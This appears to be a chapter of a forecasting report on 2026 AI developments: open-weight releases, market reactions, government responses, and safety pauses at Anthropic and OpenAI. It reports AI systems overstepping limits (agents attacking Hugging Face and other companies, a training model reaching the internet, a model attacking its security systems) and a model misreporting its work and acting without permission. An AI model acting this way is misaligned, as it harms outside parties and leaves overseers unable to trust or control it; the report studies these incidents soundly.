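Releasing the weights was Moonshot AI's choice, but it became predictable at launch, when Moonshot promised in *Kimi K3* (2026) to publish them by July 27. Hugging Face, the website that hosts most open models, displayed a countdown, and Moonshot kept its promise.

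K3's capability was harder to foresee. Moonshot had already published K3's two main design changes, but the model had 2.8 trillion parameters, about 2.8 times as many as K2.6. Before the launch, the best open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored about five points below the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several tests. K3 came third on that index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A forecaster could have expected an open model to come close to the best closed models, but *China's Moonshot unveils AI model, fuelling tech rout*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says K3's performance surprised the market.

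### The two market reactions

Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared share prices around the two releases. He measured price changes from the close on the first day of each window to the close on the last, so the R1 window covers one day of trading and the K3 window covers two.

| | R1, January 24–27, 2025 | K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
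| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Zhipu | – | −35.1% |
| MiniMax, another Chinese laboratory | – | −17.1% |

The American indices fell by almost the same amount after both releases, but different companies' shares fell most. Taboga's explanation is that R1 made it seem that advanced AI would need fewer chips, while K3 mainly gave Zhipu and MiniMax a strong new competitor. The fear of lower demand for chips looks mistaken so far, since Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026.

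Other news makes the comparison unreliable, and the matching index figures could easily be a coincidence. Companies were reporting earnings in both windows. In July 2026, investors were also reassessing semiconductor shares, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Taboga doesn't separate these effects or subtract the usual market movement, which the event studies described earlier do. He warns that the falls aren't even upper bounds on the effect of the releases, because good news may have offset part of it.

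Zhipu's shares may have started falling before K3 came out. The Straits Times reports a one-day fall of 28%. If that was the closing figure for July 17, the shares had already lost about 10% on July 16. Some reports date the launch July 16 and others July 17, probably because of time zones, so K3 may have come out after the Hong Kong exchange closed on July 16. An early fall could reflect a leak, but Asian technology shares in general were also falling.

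### Why the reaction to R1 came a week late

Machine-learning specialists noticed R1 immediately, but public attention peaked a week later, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026). By January 27, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US app chart. Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value.

That fall can't show whether the release was predictable, because the release was already public and investors were changing their minds about its consequences. The simplest explanation is that they were slow to understand public information. Few of them read technical reports on AI, and somebody had to connect a training cost of $5.576 million with Nvidia's future sales. Someone who made the connection on January 20 was several days ahead of the market, but too late to influence DeepSeek's decision.

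There are other plausible explanations for the delay:

- Some of the evidence was new. DeepSeek had reported its own costs, so investors had good reason to wait for independent analyses and signs that people were using the model.
- American stock markets didn't open on January 20, a public holiday. The next day, OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on data centres, which may have offset early worries about demand for chips.
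- Investors who understood the news may have expected others to take longer. Betting against Nvidia too early can lose money even if the bet is eventually right.
- Taboga chose his windows from market commentary, which tends to focus on days when prices moved a lot. This can make an unrelated fall look like a delayed reaction, though a 17% drop in Nvidia is hard to dismiss as an ordinary bad day.

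Taboga describes the reaction to K3 as almost immediate. Investors may have learned from R1 to take Chinese releases seriously, and independent rankings of K3 appeared within a day. But shares were falling for other reasons that week, so almost any model released then would have seemed to cause an immediate reaction.

### Why notice matters more for open weights

A company can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. Moonshot, for example, stopped taking new subscriptions within days of launching K3. But once other people have copies of the weights, the developer can't recall those copies or make everyone install a safer version.

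Suppose a hypothetical model has a 5% chance of containing a dangerous flaw that testers will discover only after release. If the company can withdraw the model after a month, the expected exposure to the flaw is 0.05 months. If the weights are public and copies stay in use for two years, it is 1.2 months, or 24 times as much. Preventing the release or fixing the model beforehand is therefore worth far more when the weights will be public.

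In the earlier model of influence, the chance that the decision is still open drops to zero when the weights are published. DeepSeek published R1's weights when it announced the model, so outsiders had no time to act between the announcement and the release. Moonshot's promise to release K3's weights gave them eleven days, which was enough only for a group that already had the capacity to respond.

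Outsiders can still limit how people use a published model. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), and Moonshot recommends running them on at least 64 specialised chips. Most users therefore depend on a hosting company, which a government can regulate. Regulating hosts would work much less well for a model that runs on a laptop, or against a foreign government with its own data centres.

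Outsiders can also use advance notice to prepare for a release they can't stop. Before the weights came out, testers could try K3 on Moonshot's servers, and companies could start fixing weaknesses it might help attackers find. In an independent British test, K3's hacking abilities were far behind those of the leading models, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). The release was therefore less urgent for defenders than K3's overall ranking suggested.

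### What governments did

Governments responded to R1 mainly by restricting their own use of DeepSeek. Australia banned its products from federal systems on February 4, 2025, about two weeks after the release, and the Czech government adopted a similar restriction in July. Neither measure affected private copies of the weights. A bill to keep such models out of American federal agencies had not passed by August 2026.

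The American government considered going further but repeatedly held back. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models*, the Commerce Department circulated draft rules aimed at Chinese open models in summer 2025, but officials later dropped them. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek to a trade blacklist, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

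The release of K3 reopened the argument. White House officials accused Moonshot of distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) and said it had copied Anthropic's Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Officials also discussed a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which relays a New York Times report.

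Opponents of a ban organised within days. In a July 22 letter, 179 start-ups told the administration that losing access to foreign models would act as "a tax on intelligence", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump under pressure from all sides*. Two days later, Nvidia's Jensen Huang used his first post on X to defend open models. Executives at Microsoft, Google and Meta also lobbied against restrictions, while OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for them. The administration set aside the proposed restrictions and turned to making American models more competitive.

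A forecaster could have expected that outcome. Officials had stopped short of acting twice before, so Laplace's rule gives only a 25% chance of action the third time. Some supporters of light regulation had left the government since 2025, which was a reason to put the chance higher, but industry officials also expected no hard measures before Xi Jinping's visit in September. Because inaction was already likely, it is difficult to credit the lobbying with the whole result.

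American officials could threaten Moonshot but had no direct authority over whether it published the weights. China's government had that authority but showed no sign of wanting to stop the release. On July 18, the Beijing city government promoted K3 on its website as the world's largest open-source model.

### What rival companies did

Nine days after R1's release, OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek might have improperly distilled its models. Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025), in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, add that OpenAI cut prices twice and released its o3-mini model on January 31 "in response". The price cuts are better evidence of a response than the o3-mini release, because OpenAI had said in December that it planned to launch the model around the end of January. In August 2025, OpenAI released open-weight models of its own.

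A few days after K3's release, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 on the Artificial Analysis index. Some commentators think American laboratories keep finished models in reserve for such occasions, but Taboga notes that no public evidence confirms this. Anthropic can't have trained Opus 5 in a few days, so K3 could at most have changed Opus 5's release date.

### Beijing's draft rule and the next releases

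On October 16, 2026, China's government proposed requiring licences to export the weights of its most advanced models. The draft covers models with at least 2 trillion parameters, models trained with at least $10^{26}$ computing operations, and models in the global top ten on measures such as performance or usage. It excludes anything already public and access through a developer's servers. K3 is large enough to qualify, but its weights were already public.

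The public had until November 15 to comment on the draft rule. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that this advance notice gives laboratories a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. Even though the rule is still a draft, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since October 16. The effect on open models could still be small. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the government plans streamlined procedures for open-source exports, including automatic licences.

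US limits on Chinese companies renting chips abroad may delay their next models. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Zhipu was expected to release GLM-5.5 in November, but one source now thought it could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said its major releases, now about six months apart, could be more than a year apart if it lost all access to overseas computing power. If the limits do delay K3's successor, Washington will have influenced that release more than it influenced K3's by threatening sanctions.

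Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the gap between Chinese and leading American models to widen in the near term. He gave no probability, measure or deadline. A version that could be scored would give the chance that the best Chinese open model will trail the best closed model by more than five points on the Artificial Analysis index at the end of June 2027.

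## Safety commitments and pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a safety framework, a set of rules for what the company will do when a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. If a company follows its framework, outsiders can predict how it will respond to a dangerous model without knowing what its executives want. Both companies slowed or paused some of their work in 2026, but their frameworks only partly explain why.

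### How a framework could help forecasters

A safety framework should commit a company to specific actions when set conditions are met, rather than leaving the decision to its discretion. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't release a model with High capability until it has dealt with the risks. If a model still in development reaches the Critical level, safeguards must also "sufficiently minimize the associated risks during development, irrespective of deployment plans".

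Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it "couldn’t implement adequate mitigations before reaching the next level".

Suppose Arden, the invented company from earlier sections, makes a similar promise, and a forecaster estimates a 40% chance that one of its models will reach the stated level this year before the safeguards are ready. The chance of a pause is 40% only if the promise works perfectly. The forecaster might give an 80% chance that Arden's managers will agree that the model has reached the level, a 70% chance that the promise will still be in force, and a 75% chance that Arden will then keep it. Multiplying all four gives about a 17% chance of a pause.

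At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained after the 2025 revision that the framework's rules generally don't state how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, so they aren't "much of a commitment". Two people could read the same rule and the same test results and still disagree about whether OpenAI would release the model.

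### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic removed its promise on February 24, 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026) reports that a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" replaced the hard stop, and that Anthropic can now decide whether to continue. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for published risk reports, outside reviews of them, and commitments that depend on competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

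Anthropic argued that one company pausing alone could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

This argument is plausible if a pause by one company doesn't lead others to slow down. But competition was always the most likely reason for a company to break such a promise. If Anthropic could drop the promise once competition made it hard to keep, outsiders could rely on it only while competitive pressure was weak. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any laboratory's safety promises worthless.

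PC Gamer wrote afterward that the change probably wasn't "a huge surprise" given the state of the industry. The policy's history gives a rough estimate of how likely the change looked beforehand. Anthropic had revised the policy three times without removing the promise, so Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance that the fourth revision would remove it, which makes the removal a 2.3-bit surprise. A forecaster had public reasons to estimate a higher chance, since competition had grown and Congress hadn't passed a comprehensive AI law.

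The date was harder to estimate. The earlier gaps between versions were 392, 167 and 44 days, and by the day before the rewrite, 285 days had passed since the last version. Only the 392-day gap had been that long, and another gap of the same length would have put the next version in June 2026.

Anthropic then published four more versions by July 8, bringing the total to eight revisions in 1,023 days, or one every 128 days on average. Many of the changes may have been small, but someone forecasting a decision a year ahead should expect Anthropic to have revised the policy by then.

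After the rewrite, according to Mowshowitz, many people expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety but do nothing that would interfere much with its business plans. In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which chief executive Dario Amodei called substantial. The prediction now looks doubtful, though it was too vague to score.

### OpenAI's Critical rule and GPT-6 Astra

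OpenAI's framework faced its most important test in August 2026. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. The main events took less than a month:

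- On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra. The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced stricter security and paused internal Astra work that didn't yet meet the new standard.
- On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. So was the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.
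- On August 28, OpenAI restarted that large run.
- On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified Astra as Critical, the first model to reach that level. It also judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release.
- On September 3, OpenAI began giving Astra to selected organisations.

The framework was a good guide to the kind of response OpenAI would make. It required safeguards during development, and OpenAI added them. OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI acted 25 days before it was sure that Astra was Critical, so a forecaster who assumed that the rule would apply only after a formal classification would have expected the restrictions later than they came.

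The rule was a poor guide to the release date. The rollout began only two days after OpenAI announced the Critical classification. OpenAI had spent August working on the safeguards and announced the classification when it thought they were ready. On September 1, it still gave outsiders no date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The classification was more useful for predicting the limits on Astra's hacking abilities, and OpenAI announced those limits in the same post as the classification.

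A forecaster who had seen OpenAI's test results on August 25 might still not have been able to predict whether its leaders would accept them, because the framework sets no pass mark. The results showed large improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests of attempts to get around the model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for the older model. In 56% of runs of another test, the older model attacked the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task, which Astra never did.

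All these results come from OpenAI, which had a commercial interest in releasing the model. The company also decided whether its own safeguards were sufficient. Outsiders couldn't check that judgement from the published figures, though it may have been right.

### The pauses of 2026

The table lists the main pauses, along with OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, as they stood in early December 2026.

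| Company and trigger | Decision | Disclosure | Resumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July | Pause reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | August 18 | After two weeks, before the disclosure |
| OpenAI: Astra might be Critical | Pause internal Astra work below the new security standard | August 7 | In stages, with much still paused on August 18 |
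| OpenAI: both of these concerns | Hold back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | August 18 | August 28 |
| OpenAI: a model in training reached the internet on September 20 | Pause training of its most capable models | By September 25 | Around the end of September |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra did badly in safety tests | Cancel its October release | September 28, in the press | None, but OpenAI plans to build on the model |
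| Anthropic: no incident, according to Amodei | Delay the first stage of training its next model | November 30 | Planned for January 2027 |

The Astra finding reached the public within a day. OpenAI took longer to disclose its two-week pause, doing so about two to four weeks after it began. OpenAI gave no start date, but said that the pause followed the Hugging Face attack and was over by August 18. It therefore began between about July 21, when OpenAI announced that its models were responsible for the attack, and August 4. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the pause as news on August 18, when it was too late to ask OpenAI to extend it.

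Outsiders had a better chance of influencing the large run, which OpenAI disclosed ten days before restarting it. A standing team that needs a week would have had enough time, though OpenAI hadn't said when the run would restart.

The September pause became public within five days of the incident. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that it lasted for the rest of the month, so outsiders again had only a few days before training resumed. By late October, OpenAI had decided to train its most advanced models without access to the live internet, using stored copies of web pages instead. This lasting change to how OpenAI trains its models may matter more than ten days of lost training.

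Anthropic probably decided to delay the training some time before it announced the delay on November 30. Press reports don't give the date of the decision, but WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says the training was due to start in November.

### How surprising the pauses were

The main accounts of these pauses cite no market odds, so a forecaster has to estimate how surprising they were in another way. A forecaster who believed that OpenAI had paused training in none of the 30 months from January 2024 to June 2026 could apply Laplace's rule, which would put the chance of a pause in July at 1 in 32, or about 3%. A pause that month would then be a surprise of 5 bits.

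OpenAI held back work in both July and August. The same method applied to all 32 months would then give a 9% chance of another pause in September, while counting only the two months since the attack would give 75%. The September pause was a surprise of 3.5 bits under the first estimate and 0.4 bits under the second. Using only the months since the attack was the better choice, because the attack had changed both what OpenAI was looking for and how it responded. But two months is very little evidence, and a forecaster in late August could reasonably have thought that the new safeguards would prevent another pause.

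A contract on these events would also have needed a careful definition of "pause", because a trader who correctly predicted everything Anthropic would do could still have lost a bet on whether it would "pause". Amodei wrote in the essay announcing the delay that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report, describes a pause in the general release of new frontier models as well as the training delay. The Associated Press mentions only the training delay.

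Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but this does not show that investors welcomed the delay. Anthropic had gone public on November 19, so there were only six earlier trading days, far too few for an event study. Large moves were also already common, as its market value had fallen from $2 trillion on the first day to around $1.3 trillion.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

24 Канал's *OpenAI скасувала оновлення для моделі Astra через проблеми з безпекою* reports that OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra just before its annual developer conference, where people expected the company to announce the model.

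GPT-6.1 Astra wrote better than its predecessor and needed less human help with long tasks. However, it was more likely to mislead users about what it had done, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). It also sometimes started tasks without permission and tried to use outside services when this might be unsafe. Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026) also reports that it failed honesty tests.

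These were problems with the model's behaviour, so a forecast based only on capability levels would have missed them. Extrapolating from the behaviour of earlier models would have been misleading too. On September 1, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best did what people intended, and had singled out its respect for restrictions and its tendency to stay within its authorised scope. Four weeks later, OpenAI cancelled Astra's successor, partly because the new model was worse at staying within its limits.

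InfoCity reports that the September training pause didn't apply to GPT-6.1 Astra, although the pause and the cancellation of Astra's release became public within days of each other. OpenAI cancelled the release because of the test results, and planned to use the same base for further training and new models in the GPT-6 series.

OpenAI has since added more points at which it can stop a model. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026), the company says a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. It also says these requirements slow releases. A forecaster who relies on the gaps between OpenAI's earlier releases should therefore expect somewhat longer gaps now, though there have been too few releases under the new rules to estimate how much longer.

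### What came before the pauses and what caused them

Many people called for slower AI development in the autumn of 2026, but some of these calls came too late to have caused the pauses they might be credited with. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urged companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, but he published the essay on September 12, after OpenAI's July and August pauses had ended.

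OpenAI attributed those pauses to the Hugging Face attack and the Astra finding. The attack is the better explanation for the two-week pause. If that pause began soon after July 21, it ended before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on August 6, so the framework's Critical rule would not have caused it. OpenAI wrote in August that it needed a broader approach than the current framework.

The September pause came eight days after Amodei's essay, but it also followed an incident at OpenAI. Sam Altman said pacing had been a "primary topic" at OpenAI in the weeks before the essay, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The essay may have made it easier for OpenAI to stop training, but an incident like this would probably have led to a pause anyway, as one had in July. Reports differ on what triggered the pause. InfoCom links it to the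 September 20 incident, while the Associated Press tied it to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer.

The influence of *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter by employees of frontier laboratories, is harder to judge. Amodei linked to the letter in September and used its title as the name for his own goal, but that is weak evidence that the letter changed a decision. The reasons he gave for changing his mind were the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing role in building its own successors. The letter may still have mattered, because employees can have a lot of influence over companies that depend on them, as Altman's return in 2023 showed.

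Anthropic's November delay has the most possible explanations:

- Amodei had publicly argued for slower progress in September, and doing nothing would have made him look insincere.
- METR, the testing organisation, had reported a few weeks before the delay that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.
- OpenAI had already paused training and held back a model, so Anthropic risked losing less ground by waiting. This fits Anthropic's February argument, which was about pausing alone.
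- Anthropic needed time for practical work. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. These explanations are compatible, and it's impossible to tell from the public evidence how much each one mattered. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists several interpretations of the September essay, including the cynical one that it was marketing for the share sale. The delay itself is harder to explain as marketing for the sale, because Anthropic announced it 11 days after its shares started trading.

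Hugging Face was probably the outsider with the clearest influence. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* notes that Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. Without that detection, OpenAI might have learned of the attack later, or not at all. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked about it. Hugging Face and the newspaper found or pursued evidence that the companies then had to deal with, which didn't require predicting the companies' decisions.

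### Evaluators and governments

In his September essay, Amodei made one promise that Anthropic could keep on its own, which was to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November.

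These evaluators could hear about a decision while managers are still discussing it. If an evaluator learns of 90% of decisions in time, 80% of those are still open, and the evaluator's advice shifts the outcome by only 5 percentage points, the earlier model of influence gives an expected influence of 3.6 points, compared with 2.8 for the standing team that waits outside the company for news. The evaluators' job is to check whether the company follows its own rules, report incidents and help assess its models. They cannot stop a training run, so their influence depends on whether managers listen to them or fear what they might report.

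Governments had the power to require a slowdown but mostly didn't want one. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal and that Xi Jinping dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". OpenAI's August posts don't attribute its pauses to any regulator. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House did encourage measures similar to embedded evaluators in a voluntary accord with the leading companies.

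In that second essay, published on November 30, Amodei asked for laws that would block the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved enough. Until February, Anthropic had promised to do something close to this on its own. A law would answer the company's objection to pausing alone, at least within one country, and Anthropic couldn't drop the law as it dropped its promise. GovAI notes that company frameworks have served as a basis for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

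### OpenAI's proposed measure

Hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set level. OpenAI said that it had lost ground to competitors because of its own pause, which it had begun without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. It left open how the limits would be enforced.

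OpenAI suggested basing the levels on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other tests. Perplexity is closely related to the measure of surprise used for forecasts:

$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{\bar S}$$

where $\bar S$ is the model's average surprise in bits per token. A model with an average surprise of 3 bits has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better.

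A trigger like this could make the timing of decisions more predictable. Perplexity tends to fall smoothly as companies train larger models, so a forecaster could extend the trend to estimate when a model would pass a published level. Nobody could do this for the Critical cyber level, because it depends on expert judgement about attacks. Like the forecast for chess ratings, this would be a capability forecast, but it would also predict when a company has to prove that its safeguards work.

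The proposal has serious problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. A company close to a limit could therefore choose a favourable test text, or improve its model in ways that perplexity doesn't measure.

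### The decision due in January

Outsiders got more notice of Anthropic's next decision than of any of OpenAI's pauses. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Outsiders therefore had at least a month between the announcement and the earliest planned start of training. They also knew that Anthropic would be deciding whether to extend the delay, though not how much progress would be enough.

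Judging by OpenAI's record, Anthropic's training will probably start on time. OpenAI's two-week pause, its hold on the large run and its September pause all ended within about six weeks. Laplace's rule applied to those three cases gives an 80% chance that Anthropic's delay will also end within about six weeks. But Anthropic is a different company with a different kind of training run, so it may not behave the same way, and it called six weeks a minimum.

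A group that wants a longer delay could ask Anthropic in December to publish its conditions for starting. Published conditions would give forecasters something specific to predict and the embedded evaluators something specific to check.
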